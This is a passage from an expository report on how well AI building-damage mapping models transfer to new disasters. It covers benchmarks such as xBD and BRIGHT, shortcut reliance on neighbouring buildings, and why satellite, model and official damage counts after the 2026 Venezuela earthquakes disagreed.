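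xView2 did not test whether a model works on a new disaster. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main contests in the field and lists xView2 among those with no unseen events. Cioppa and colleagues add that the xBD documentation doesn't make clear whether the same places appear in both the training and test images. If they do, a test image may show the street next to one the model trained on.

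Guo and colleagues cite three studies from 2019 and 2020 (lead authors Nex, Valentijn and Benson) as evidence that models lose accuracy on hazards and regions missing from their training data, and that the original score is a poor guide to the size of the loss. In *On Transfer Learning for Building Damage Assessment from Satellite Imagery*, Bouchard, Rancourt and colleagues (2022) scored a model on each of 18 xBD disasters, with and without extra training on that disaster. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1.

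| Disaster | Without extra training | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa fire, United States | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Joplin tornado, United States | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Nepal flooding | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Sunda tsunami, Indonesia | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Hurricane Michael, United States | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Mexico earthquake | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Without extra training, the average score over all 18 disasters was 0.59, but eight scored above 0.75 and seven below 0.5. Poor results were also hard to predict. xBD contains three other hurricanes, two of them also in the United States, yet the model failed on Hurricane Michael until it had trained on images of that storm. Results like this are the main argument for the per-event models described earlier.

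Kshirsagar and colleagues looked for a regional pattern by setting aside a tenth of the images from each of 17 places in xBD and scoring the three best xView2 programs on them. The table shows some of the winning program's F1 scores.

| Place and disaster | No damage | Minor | Major | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri, wind | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Texas, flood | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
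| Arkansas, flood | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Nepal, flood | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Mexico, earthquake | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Sunda, tsunami | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They conclude that the programs work better in temperate parts of the United States than elsewhere, and that Nepal had the worst results even though it had the most training images. Their figures don't support the claim about Nepal. Its score for major damage was among the best of the 17, and Mexico, Guatemala and Sunda did far worse overall. The American floods also had very low scores for destroyed buildings, so the type of disaster seems to matter at least as much as the country. Some of the zero scores may only mean that the test images contained very few buildings of that grade.

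Since these images came from disasters already in xBD, the scores are probably higher than they would be for a new one. Kshirsagar and colleagues also tested ways to adapt a model to three places that were not in its training data. Training on labelled images from the new place, combined with extra image processing, raised the scores for minor and major damage by 41% and 60%. A method that used unlabelled images raised them by 24% and 40%. Labelled images helped most, but people have to label them after the disaster.

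### The BRIGHT challenge

The 2026 BRIGHT challenge directly measured how much accuracy programs lose on a new disaster. Chen and colleagues gave teams a sharp optical image from before each disaster and a radar image from after it. The teams' programs had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The training data covered about 245,000 buildings in 14 disasters. In the development phase, the organisers scored the programs on other images of those disasters. In the final phase, they scored them only on two 2025 disasters absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

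The score was mean average precision (mAP). Average precision summarises how precise a program remains as its confidence cut-off falls and it finds more buildings. A building counts as found only if its predicted outline overlaps the true one by a required amount. mAP averages these scores over the three grades and over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. A perfect program would score 1.

The team with the best score on familiar disasters, 0.513, scored only 0.069 on the new disasters in the final phase, where the top two teams scored 0.182 and 0.181. Every team that competed in both phases lost accuracy, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.35. An agency that had picked the first-phase leader as its supplier would have missed teams that were more accurate on new disasters.

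Chen and colleagues suggest that some teams fitted their programs to the first leaderboard, which accepted up to 20 submissions a day, but this can't explain most of the drop. Participants made only 1,289 submissions in total, and the score of the baseline program, which the organisers had no reason to fit to the leaderboard, fell by 89%, from 0.184 to 0.021.

Part of the problem was that the new disasters had a different mix of damage. In the California images, 65% of the buildings were destroyed, while in Jamaica most were damaged but standing. A program learns from its training data how common each grade is, and sets its cut-offs accordingly. The winning team's software identified the type of disaster and, for a wildfire, lowered the cut-off for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged". It then retrained on its own most confident labels for the new images. These steps, along with combining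 several models, raised the team's score from 0.110 to 0.182, and its entry was the only ranked one to exceed 0.1 on the wildfire. This retraining needs no human labels, but it can reinforce a program's mistakes, and the challenge didn't measure how often that happened.

The middle grade, "damaged", was a separate problem. On familiar disasters, the runner-up's program had an average precision of 0.41 for destroyed buildings and 0.04 for damaged ones. A variant raised the score for damaged buildings to 0.11 but lowered the score for destroyed ones to 0.30. The team had moved the boundary between the two grades without making it much clearer. When the team held back whole disasters from training, the score for damaged buildings fell almost to zero. In the final, where damaged buildings were much more common, the leading teams scored higher on that grade than on any other. A grade's score therefore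 depends as much on the mix of damage in the test as on how hard the grade is to recognise.

A score of 0.18 reflects poor outlines as well as wrong labels, so it doesn't mean that 18% of the labels were right. Most relief maps avoid the outline problem by starting from existing footprints. Other tests show a smaller loss. Cioppa and colleagues report the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. Models trained on the BRIGHT images reached under 40% on a new disaster, compared with about 50% when they had labels from it. A single labelled example from the new disaster raised the best model from 39.4% to 43.2%.

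The challenge was easier than a real response in one respect, because the organisers had already aligned the optical and radar images. Automatic alignment still leaves errors of several metres, which can be the width of a house. Two disasters are also too few to estimate the typical loss of accuracy, and they differed from the training data in season and sensor as well as in damage.

### Mandalay and the problem of rare damage

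In 2025 the International Charter and the European Space Agency ran a contest only for earthquakes. It had an eight-week training phase followed by a ten-day "stress test", according to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Announcing the Launch of the AI Model Challenge for Disaster Response*. ESA Φ-lab's *AI for Earthquake Response* lists the final test sites as Mandalay and the west of Antakya. The training data included Türkiye, so the Antakya site was probably a new area from an earthquake already in the training data.

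The best program had an overall F1 of 0.71, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Earthquake Response*, a 2026 paper on the results. That is much higher than the BRIGHT scores, but the task was easier because programs only had to separate damaged buildings from undamaged ones and had optical images from after the earthquake. ESA Φ-lab reports that the final ranking gave 40% of the weight to the training phase. If the 0.71 is that weighted score, a program that scored 0.85 in the training phase would have needed only 0.62 in the second phase.

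Mandalay was hard to assess because only 0.2% of its nearly half a million buildings were damaged, according to Space Daily's *AI challenge advances satellite-based disaster mapping* (2025). That is about 1,000 buildings. Suppose a model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99% everywhere.

| | District with 30% damaged | Mandalay, 0.2% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 97% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

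In Mandalay, this model would correctly mark about 800 buildings as damaged and wrongly mark about 5,000 sound ones. Its specificity would have to be 99.84% for half of the marked buildings to be damaged. So a low F1 after a new disaster doesn't prove that a model has failed to transfer. An agency needs the recall and specificity for each site to tell whether it has.

The contest also tested whether programs could handle images from different satellites. Its images came from eight kinds of satellite, while xBD's came from one company's satellites. Satellites differ in resolution and colour, and they photograph a city from different angles. In an image taken at a slant, the roof of a tall building appears shifted away from its base. If the earlier and later images were taken from different angles, the roof appears to have moved, and software that looks for change may mistake this for damage.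 Cioppa and colleagues warn that the sharpest images make this problem worse.

### Judging a building by its neighbours

Models can also do well on xBD by predicting a building's damage from the street around it instead of from the building itself. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published a test of how much models depend on this shortcut.

The xBD test images contained 704 damaged buildings whose neighbours within about 30 metres were mostly intact, and 544 intact buildings whose neighbours were mostly damaged. The nine models, which had similar overall scores, missed up to half of these damaged buildings and marked 22% to 43% of these intact ones as damaged. Models that did better on one group tended to do worse on the other. The xView2 winner had the highest overall score of the nine but came fifth on these buildings.

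An isolated damaged building might be harder to recognise. To separate the two explanations, Guo and colleagues cut buildings out of the before and after images, with a 4-pixel rim, and pasted them onto empty ground in other scenes. They moved 500 damaged buildings into intact surroundings and 500 intact ones into badly damaged surroundings. The building's pixels stayed the same, so any change in the answer had to come from the surroundings. They ran this test on seven of the nine models, and the results exclude floods.

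| What the model was shown | Share marked as damaged |
|---|---|
| Damaged building moved among intact ones | 11–23% |
| Intact building moved among badly damaged ones | 73–87% |
| The same spot among badly damaged buildings, with the building erased | 56–89% |

In the last row, most models usually reported damage where there was no building. These results probably exaggerate the effect, since a pasted building can look odd, and the models missed far more of the moved buildings than of real isolated ones. But a model given only the building and its rim still recognised about 90% of the moved damaged buildings, so the images did contain evidence of the damage.

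Even that model missed 38% to 46% of the real isolated buildings that were destroyed, at least six times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed streets. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a second cause, which is that isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different from the spread of debris in a flattened district.

Their remedy leaves the existing model alone and adds two small ones. One sees only the building and its rim. The other sees the surroundings too, but in training it often saw buildings with their surroundings swapped for those of another building, so that it learned not to rely on them. It also saw rare, isolated cases five times as often. The final grade is the one with the highest product of the three models' probabilities:

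chosen grade = the grade *c* that maximises p₁(*c*) × p₂(*c*) × p₃(*c*)

In a simplified case with two grades, suppose the original model gives a lone collapsed house a 20% chance of being damaged, and the other two give it 90% and 60%. The product for "damaged" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108 and the product for "intact" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.032, so the house is mapped as damaged. A more confident model can thus outweigh a less confident one, and the original does not need to be retrained.

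With the remedy, the models marked 27–44% of moved intact buildings as damaged, down from 73–87%. It helped much less with real isolated damage. Five of the nine models found more of it, one found the same amount and three found slightly less, and all nine still missed at least a third. On xBD, the main benefit is therefore fewer false alarms in badly hit streets. Models that used radar for the later image found only about one in ten isolated damaged buildings, with or without the remedy.

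Guo and colleagues then tested three of the models on İslahiye, which was not in the training data. The town had 72 destroyed buildings.

| Model | Destroyed buildings graded as destroyed | With the remedy | Macro-F1 on xBD | Macro-F1 in İslahiye | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS | 1 | About 23 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| MambaBDA | 23 | About 30 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| xView2 winner | 22 | About 30 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

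Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each damage grade. A blank map of İslahiye, with no damage marked, would score 0.32 because it would get nearly all the intact buildings right and nothing else. ChangeOS scored 0.81 on xBD but barely beat the blank map in İslahiye, even though the town was easier in one way, with three grades instead of four. With the remedy, the best result still identified only about 30 of the 72 destroyed buildings.

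Snow had fallen on the edge of the town between the two images, and this change in the surroundings led the models to make the opposite error. MambaBDA marked 11 of 38 intact buildings there as damaged, and the remedy removed nine of those false alarms. The remedy helped with both kinds of error in a town that was new to all the models, but one town can't show how well it would work elsewhere.

Results on a special test can be misleading. In an earlier attempt to solve the problem, Melamed and colleagues trained a model on artificial scenes with one damaged building pasted among intact ones. When Guo and colleagues repeated this, the model found 88% of the pasted buildings in new artificial scenes, but it did no better than before on real buildings that differed from their neighbours because it had learned to recognise the artificial scenes.

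### Drone images

Drone images are much sharper than satellite images, but models that use them also have to work in new places. Texas A&M (2026) reports that its CLARKE system grades building damage from drone images in minutes, which otherwise takes 18 to 24 hours. The university has trained 125 emergency responders from 63 agencies to use CLARKE, and responders used it in Florida and Pennsylvania after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Its models were trained on images of more than 21,000 houses in ten disasters.

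The university's account gives no accuracy figures for either hurricane. Cioppa and colleagues list a drone dataset of 21,716 buildings, all in the United States, which is probably the data the system was trained on. If so, good results after an American hurricane would be weak evidence of how well it would assess concrete apartment blocks after an earthquake.

An agency also cannot assume that a score from satellite images applies to drone images. In the hurricane study described earlier, people often labelled the same building differently in satellite and drone images. (The study's lead author, Tom Manzini, also works on CLARKE.) A satellite model that reproduced the satellite labels perfectly would still disagree with the drone labels for more than a quarter of the buildings. Training a model on both sets of labels would teach it contradictory answers.

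Drone images also have to line up with the building footprints. Cioppa and colleagues, citing another study by Manzini and colleagues, warn of serious shifts in position. Guo and colleagues could correct the satellite image of İslahiye by moving the whole image. But software stitches a drone map together from many photographs, so the shift may vary from street to street, in which case one correction would not fix it.

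### What one average score hides

Cioppa and colleagues argue that the field relies too much on single scores, especially F1, which does not show the balance between recall and precision. A contest judged on one score also pushes entrants towards similar programs. In the Charter's contest, the results were so close that the organisers recognised four teams.

A ranking on one set of images doesn't predict the ranking on another, as the BRIGHT results confirm. A striking example from another field is a contest for spotting illegal waste dumps. All the programs did acceptably on the test images, but on the final images none had a higher F1 than random guessing.

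Cioppa and colleagues propose using several scores and paying more attention to whether the ranking of methods is stable than to the scores themselves. This is sensible for choosing between suppliers, but it doesn't help an agency decide whether to send crews out based on a map, because the best of ten programs may still miss half the damage. For that decision, the agency needs recall and precision, preferably from disasters of the same kind.

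Chen and colleagues recommend breaking the results down further, with separate figures for each disaster, each damage grade and the share of buildings found. Guo and colleagues would add separate figures for buildings that match their neighbours and buildings that don't, and would report floods separately. For a relief agency, the scores by disaster are probably the most useful. An agency that saw only the average of 0.59 from Bouchard and colleagues would not suspect that the model had almost completely failed on two of the 18 disasters.

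### A sealed examination

Cioppa and colleagues favour a "sealed exam", an idea they credit to Cruz and Aji, to stop developers from fitting their programs to the test. Developers submit their finished programs, and an independent body runs them all in the same way on images the developers have never seen. It then publishes the images, the correct labels and the scoring code so that anyone can check the results. Each exam therefore needs new images.

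The alternative is to keep the test data secret permanently. Cioppa and colleagues call such data "golden samples" and consider them the safest basis for a government choosing a supplier. But outsiders can't check the results or find mistakes in the labels. Repeated submissions also weaken the secrecy, because each score reveals a little about the answers. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in general reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks, and they acknowledged this risk.

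A sealed test could guarantee that nobody had tuned a program to it and that every program was tested on the same images. The guarantee would be strongest if the examiners collected the programs before the next disaster and then tested them on images from it, since no training data could contain those images.

The examination could not guarantee the result in the disaster after that. Cioppa and colleagues accept this limit for any test. The scores from Bouchard and colleagues give an idea of its size. They had a standard deviation of 0.28 from one disaster to another. If future disasters vary as much, the 95% margin on a program's average score would be roughly

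1.96 × 0.28 ÷ √(number of disasters)

The margin of error in the average score is about 0.39 with two disasters, as in the BRIGHT challenge, and about 0.17 with ten. The Charter responds to about four earthquakes a year, according to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *AI Model Challenge for Earthquake Response*, so testing programs on ten new earthquakes would take about two and a half years, and by then developers would have replaced them. Even if the average were known exactly, the score on the next disaster would be very uncertain, because individual scores ranged from 0.01 to 0.92.

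Any errors in the reference labels, including missed hidden damage, would also carry over into the examination. If the examiners aligned the images beforehand, the results would not show how well a program works when a footprint is 5 metres out of place.

A rule that developers must submit finished programs would exclude Microsoft's approach, which trains a model only after the disaster. To include it, the examiners could let each team's analysts label the new images for a fixed time, say two hours, and then score the finished map. They could also give UNOSAT's analysts the same images and a longer time limit for corrections, which would show how much the extra hours improve accuracy.

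## Why maps of the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes disagreed

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. Within a week, relief agencies had several damage counts and no time to test them. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, researchers at two US universities, estimated from satellite radar that the earthquakes had probably damaged or destroyed 58,870 buildings. On 29 June, Jorge Rodríguez, president of Venezuela's National Assembly, presented the official count of 855 damaged buildings, including 189 that had collapsed. Bernama's *Venezuela Earthquakes May Have Damaged Nearly 59,000 Buildings* reported both figures, which differ by a factor of about 69.

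Much of the disagreement among the Venezuelan counts arises because they covered different areas and defined damage differently. Some conflicts remain after allowing for those differences, mainly in Caracas.

### How radar detects damage

The figure of 58,870 came from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite that passed over on 25 June, the day after the earthquakes. Persistent cloud limited the optical images, according to *Supporting the International Response* by UN-SPIDER, the UN programme that helps responders obtain satellite data. Sentinel-1 uses microwaves with a wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres, which pass through cloud with little loss.

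Each radar echo has a strength and a phase, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. The phase depends on the exact distance to every wall, roof and kerb in the pixel. If nothing there has moved, a second pass from almost the same position in orbit records almost the same pattern. Coherence measures how alike the two patterns are within a small window of neighbouring pixels:

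coherence = |sum of (first echo × conjugate of second echo)| ÷ √(sum of |first echo|² × sum of |second echo|²)

The echoes are complex numbers, and multiplying one by the conjugate of the other gives a product whose phase is the change in phase between them. Take four pixels with equally strong echoes. If the phase changed by 20° in all four, the products add up and the coherence is 1. If it changed by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, they cancel out and the coherence is 0.

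A street that shifts as one block keeps its coherence because the phase changes uniformly across it. Scientists use that change to measure how far the ground moved. NASA's *Where Venezuela’s Earthquakes Shifted the Ground* does this by comparing passes from 13 and 18 June with passes from 25 and 30 June. When a building collapses, its rubble reflects the microwaves from new positions, so the phases change in unrelated ways and coherence falls.

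Coherence also varies in undamaged places, so a program needs to know what is normal for each spot:

drop = coherence of two passes before the earthquake − coherence of one pass before and one after

A drop from a normal score of 0.8 to 0.3 shows that a city block has changed in an unusual way, but the method may miss a collapsed house on a wooded slope, where the normal score of 0.2 can hardly fall further.

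The method reacts to any change in the surface. Rain, growing plants, landslides, new tents and excavators can all lower coherence. In a NASA article on the 2023 Türkiye earthquakes, carried by SciTechDaily, dark red pixels on a radar map mark likely severe damage or changes to the landscape. NASA offers a landslide layer for Venezuela based on Sentinel-1, so a change in the radar echo there could mean a collapsed house or a landslide. Radar can also miss damage. UN-SPIDER reports that one analysis of sharper radar images showed "low damage" in central Valencia, but that masking over rubble might conceal severe damage there.

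Radar maps of this kind are also coarse, because the program has to average over a window to calculate coherence. The pixels on the 2023 map were about 30 metres across, or 900 square metres, which is enough for half a dozen small houses. If one of six houses in a pixel collapses, the program may mark all six as damaged, or it may mark none because the five intact houses keep the coherence high. A total based on such pixels can therefore be much too high or much too low.

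Free radar images contain information about individual buildings. *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024) describes a statistical test for changes in Sentinel-1 data and evaluates it on more than half a million labelled building footprints in 12 cities in Ukraine, Palestine, Syria and Iraq. The test ranked a random damaged building above a random intact one 88% of the time in Ukraine and 81% of the time in Gaza. Those scores are for war damage and a different method from the one used for the Venezuelan map, whose error nobody had measured. Zol FM quotes NASA, which distributed the map, as calling it preliminary and not yet validated.

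The World Food Programme (2026) has a similar tool, Augmented Building Damage Assessment (ABDA), which compares Sentinel-1 observations from before and after a disaster and matches the results to building footprints. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, ABDA assessed 2.1 million buildings across 150,000 square kilometres in under five hours, for less than $20. It marked 8,918 of the 81,266 buildings in the city of Pereira, or 11%, as damaged. The agency gives no error rate. Even with a specificity of 99%, ABDA would mark about 21,000 sound buildings across the region as damaged.

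### The counts side by side

Microsoft's lab mapped the coast of La Guaira, the worst-hit state, with the method it had used in Jamaica. Robinson and colleagues report that five optical scenes covered about 210 square kilometres and 72,000 buildings. Cloud hid 3,000 of the buildings, and the model flagged 8,400 of the rest.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) ran its own model, fAIr, on six towns and cities. It published the results on a dataset page, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, and revised all the counts on 2 July after rerunning the software.

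Copernicus analysts focused on 13 areas, according to EU Space's *Two earthquakes leave severe damage across northern Venezuela*. By 2 July they had produced 25 damage maps, which the JRC (2026) summarised in three grades: destroyed, damaged and possibly damaged. ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes* reports that Copernicus found more than 3,000 damaged buildings, but does not specify whether that total includes the "possibly damaged" ones. UN-SPIDER also lists a Wuhan University map of part of the Capital District.

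| Source | Area | Images | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Van Den Hoek | Whole affected region | Sentinel-1 radar, 25 June | Buildings with an abrupt surface change | 58,870 |
| Microsoft | La Guaira coast | Five optical scenes, dates not given | Buildings the model flagged | 8,400 of 69,000 visible |
| HOT | Six towns and cities | Optical, 26–29 June | Minor damage or worse | 22,069 of 220,350 |
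| HOT | Six towns and cities | Optical, 26–29 June | Major damage or destroyed | 3,660 of 220,350 |
| Copernicus | 13 chosen areas | Satellite images, including one from 26 June | Damage visible to analysts | Over 3,000 |
| Wuhan University | Part of the Capital District | Optical, date not given | Damaged, without grades | 2,194 of 8,505 |
| Government | Affected states | None | Damaged buildings on record by 29 June | 855 |

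Another early figure, over 2,500 damaged structures, appears in PAHO's *Situation Report No.3* (2026), from the Pan American Health Organization.

### Differences in area and definition

The radar estimate and Microsoft's count are compatible because Microsoft mapped one stretch of coast and the radar estimate covers several states. An English summary of BBC News Mundo's *Satellite map shows scale of destruction in La Guaira* (2026) obscured this difference by placing nearly all 59,000 damaged buildings in La Guaira. If that were right, the number of damaged buildings in the state would equal about 82% of all the buildings on Microsoft's map.

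The choice of which damage grades to count matters just as much. HOT's total is six times as high when it includes minor damage. The choice can also change which town looks worst hit.

| Area | Buildings | Image resolution | Minor or worse | Major or worse | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 0.34 m | 13,827 (8.8%) | 1,753 (1.1%) | 246 (0.16%) |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 0.34 m | 3,244 (17.6%) | 564 (3.1%) | 140 (0.76%) |
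| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 0.5 m | 3,063 (12.5%) | 851 (3.5%) | 285 (1.16%) |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 0.5 m | 434 (8.1%) | 123 (2.3%) | 59 (1.10%) |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 0.33 m | 519 (21.3%) | 106 (4.3%) | 16 (0.66%) |
| Morón | 12,369 | 0.38 m | 982 (7.9%) | 263 (2.1%) | 75 (0.61%) |

Caraballeda looks slightly less damaged than Caracas if every damage grade counts, but seven times worse if only destroyed buildings count. The second ranking is the one a rescue coordinator needs, and it fits the Copernicus reports, which according to ESA name Caraballeda among the most seriously damaged places. Image quality may explain part of the reversal. Minor damage is harder to see in images with 0.5-metre resolution, and of the four towns in La Guaira state, the two with sharper images have the highest shares of minor damage.

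Microsoft's and HOT's maps overlap in La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda. HOT's model marked 14% of the buildings in these three towns with minor damage or worse and 3.2% with major damage or worse, while Microsoft's flagged 12% of the visible buildings along its stretch of coast. The two results agree closely if Microsoft's map includes light damage, but if it shows only serious damage, its percentage is about four times HOT's. Robinson and colleagues don't give the damage cut-off for Venezuela, or any precision or recall, so a user can't tell which. The maps also cover different areas, and Microsoft's has about 24,000 more buildings than HOT's three towns.

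The official count is harder to reconcile with the maps. The Spanish word *edificio* often means a block of flats, so Rodríguez may have left out most small houses. The count also rose by only one building in two weeks. By 13 July it had reached 856, with 190 collapsed, according to the World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report Venezuela Earthquakes* (2026), although the authorities by then put the number of homeless people at about 17,900. Since the count hardly changed and inspections had barely begun, it was probably a list of the cases that had reached the government and not an estimate of the damage.

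ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), an analysis for relief agencies dated 3 July, compares the satellite sources state by state. It recommends reading them as a range and placing more confidence in estimates that are similar. This works when the sources cover the same state and count the same damage grades. Otherwise the low and high estimates measure different things, and the true number may lie outside the range because all the sources miss damage that isn't visible from above.

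### What inspectors found later

By August, inspectors had tagged 47,362 buildings: 27,545 green (habitable), 10,894 yellow (restricted use because of minor structural damage) and 8,923 red (no use at all). These figures come from Francisco Garcés, who heads the presidential commission in charge, as reported in MPPP's *Plan Venezuela Renace presenta balance actualizado de atención y reconstrucción* (2026), a planning ministry bulletin. He also reported that 1,219 buildings had wholly or partly collapsed in La Guaira and 274 in Caracas.

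The June count was therefore far too low as a measure of the damage. The count of collapses had risen from 189 to 1,493, though the later figure includes partial collapses, and almost 20,000 buildings had yellow or red tags.

These results make the size of the radar estimate more plausible but don't confirm it. The yellow and red tags total about a third of the estimated 58,870. An earlier bulletin, MPPP's *Vicepresidente Menéndez* (2026), lists 41,624 homes with some level of damage, which is much closer, but 25,325 of them were habitable. Many of the habitable homes presumably had cracks that no radar satellite could detect, so a similar total wouldn't show that the radar map had marked the right buildings.

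The units also vary. The ministry refers to buildings in one place and dwellings in another, so a block of 40 flats could count as one or as 40. PSUV's *Plan Venezuela Renace avanza en la evaluación de viviendas con participación comunitaria* (2026), an article from the ruling party, includes bridges and avenues in almost the same inspection total. Inspectors presumably went first to places with reported damage, so their 42% share of yellow and red tags isn't a reliable estimate for buildings they hadn't visited.

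Collapses allow a better comparison, because they are the damage on which ground inspections and satellite assessments are most likely to match. HOT's model uses the xBD scale, which counts partial collapse as "major damage".

| | HOT: destroyed | HOT: major or destroyed | Inspectors: wholly or partly collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coastal towns in La Guaira state | 500 | 1,644 | 1,219 (whole state) |
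| Caracas | 246 | 1,753 | 274 |

The model and the inspectors give similar totals on the coast, but in Caracas the model marked more than six times as many buildings as the inspectors counted. False alarms could explain both results. If the model wrongly gave 1% of sound buildings one of the two highest damage grades, it would make about 500 such errors in the coastal towns and about 1,600 in Caracas, which has three times as many buildings. The model's and inspectors' totals actually differ by 425 on the coast and 1,479 in Caracas. This doesn't prove that the false alarm rate was 1%, since the two counts may cover different areas and "major damage" also includes buildings that haven't collapsed. But a model with the same false alarm rate in both places could do fairly well on the coast and still be a poor guide to collapses in Caracas.

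In Caracas, by contrast, the radar map missed collapsed buildings. HOT's page lists the city as "assessed, none detected", but inspectors counted 274 full or partial collapses. That is fewer than two for every 1,000 buildings on HOT's map, and a scattered collapse may not lower the coherence of a window full of intact buildings. Differences in definition can't explain the disagreement, because a collapsed building counts as damaged on any scale. These missed collapses may also explain why the sources that ACAPS compared all ranked La Guaira first but disagreed about whether Carabobo or the Capital District came second.

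As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a building-by-building comparison of any of these maps with the inspections. According to the summary of the BBC report, experts on the ground had the impression that conditions were consistent with the radar map, but the map was limited in separating minor from severe damage. *Plan Venezuela Renace ha atendido más de 23 mil viviendas tras sismos* (Palacios, 2026) gives the latest official figure, the number of homes the reconstruction plan has attended to, which depends on the plan's progress as well as on the damage.

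The data for a proper comparison probably exist. Garcés's teams recorded their results in an app, and HOT, Microsoft and the radar researchers have all released map layers with locations. If the commission released the tags with coordinates, anyone could calculate each map's recall for red-tagged buildings. Precision would be harder to calculate because the inspectors didn't choose buildings at random, but inspecting a random sample of the unvisited ones would solve that problem.

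### Combining maps on a grid

In the first week, responders had only the maps, so HOT combined its own model, Microsoft's and the radar map on a grid of hexagons, assigning higher confidence where more sources agreed. On its page, HOT describes the estimates for single buildings as advisory and the neighbourhood layers as the "robust unit".

The rule is sound if the maps make their mistakes independently. For two maps with the same recall and the same false alarm rate (1 − specificity), the chance that a building both maps mark is damaged is

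chance = base rate × recall² ÷ (base rate × recall² + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate²)

With a base rate of 10%, a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a location marked on one map has a 40% chance of being damaged. If it is marked on two independent maps, the chance rises to 80%. Now suppose the second map copies the first map's result half the time, whether right or wrong, and is independent of it the other half.

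| Chance that the building is damaged | Independent maps | Second map repeats half the answers | Second map repeats every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maps mark it | 80% | 49% | 40% |
| Neither map marks it | 2.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |

With half the answers repeated, most of the benefit of the second map disappears.

The Venezuelan maps shared several data sources. HOT's and Microsoft's models both used images from the companies Vantor and Planet, and probably some of the same images, so a shadow or haze could mislead both. Microsoft and the radar researchers both took building footprints from Overture, an open collection, so a house missing from Overture would be missing from both maps.

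The two optical models were trained on different data. HOT's model was trained on xBD. As described in the previous section, models trained on xBD often miss a damaged building with intact neighbours, so two of them could easily agree that such a building is undamaged. Microsoft's model was trained on labels from the Venezuelan images, so its agreement with HOT's model is stronger evidence than agreement from a second xBD model would be. Microsoft's model also used only images taken after the earthquakes, while HOT's compared images from before and after. Microsoft's model is therefore more likely to mistake an old hole in a roof for earthquake damage.

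Grouping buildings into hexagons can make two maps agree even when they marked different buildings. Suppose that one marked building is enough to tag a hexagon, and that an intact hexagon has ten buildings. If each map wrongly marks 5% of sound buildings, each has a 40% chance of tagging that hexagon, and both will tag it 16% of the time even if their errors are independent. Both would mark any given sound building only 0.25% of the time. HOT could make its rule stricter by also recording whether both maps marked the same building footprint.

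Where its own images overlapped, Microsoft's lab removed duplicate buildings but kept any conflict between the images as a measure of uncertainty for each building. This gives reviewers a list of doubtful cases that they could not see on a merged map.

The World Bank estimated the cost with a model of shaking and building strength, which it calibrated using far more sources: radar, optical, volunteer, community and official damage data. Such a model can estimate damage where there are no images or where the images don't show it. But because the satellite maps helped calibrate the model, its agreement with them isn't independent evidence that the maps were right.

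None of these methods helps much with damage that every source misses. HOT warned that the damage in Caracas was largely inside buildings or in soft storeys and didn't show from directly overhead, so it offered its layer there only as a "screening aid" for human review. Suppose 100 buildings in a district are damaged, 50 of them in ways that don't show from overhead, and each optical map finds 80% of the other 50. One map finds 40 buildings, two independent maps find 48, and three find just under 50. A coordinator with all three maps would still miss half the damaged buildings, and would feel more certain that those buildings were sound because the maps agreed.

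Agreement between radar and optical maps deserves more weight than agreement between two optical maps, because a different kind of sensor can catch some errors that optical maps share. In the La Lucha area, a satellite that measures many narrow bands of colour recorded an unusual reading at one building, and optical images from before and after the earthquakes also suggested damage. Even with both pieces of evidence, UN-SPIDER listed the building as a case to verify, not as a confirmed finding.

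In the first week of July, a coordinator could have used the maps to justify sending teams early to the La Guaira coast, because radar, optical models and human analysts all found heavy damage there. Hexagons that only one map marked were good places to send scouts for a quick visit.

According to the World Bank, UNICEF had reported damage to 432 schools in the Capital District, about 34% of the total, by 2 July. HOT's model classified 1.1% of buildings in Caracas as having major damage or worse, and the radar map showed no damage there. Schools aren't typical buildings, and the UNICEF figure may include minor damage such as cracked plaster, but the gap was large enough to justify sending inspectors to Caracas without waiting for another image.

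## Whether a flood map can stand in for a damage map

Floods seem easier to map than earthquakes because water covers large continuous areas and radar can detect it through cloud. Since 2021, software has mapped floods worldwide without human help. The dispute is over what a flood map shows about damage. Relief agencies need to know which homes are unfit to live in, but when they have no damage map, they often count the buildings in the flooded area instead.

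After Cyclone Ditwah struck Sri Lanka in November 2025, a UNDP analysis found that floodwater had reached nearly 720,000 buildings. That is about 13 times the number of homes the storm had damaged or destroyed by 5 December, which ACAPS (2025) put at nearly 55,000. The ACAPS count leaves out shops and offices, and probably many homes that nobody had reported yet, but these can hardly explain a gap of about 665,000.

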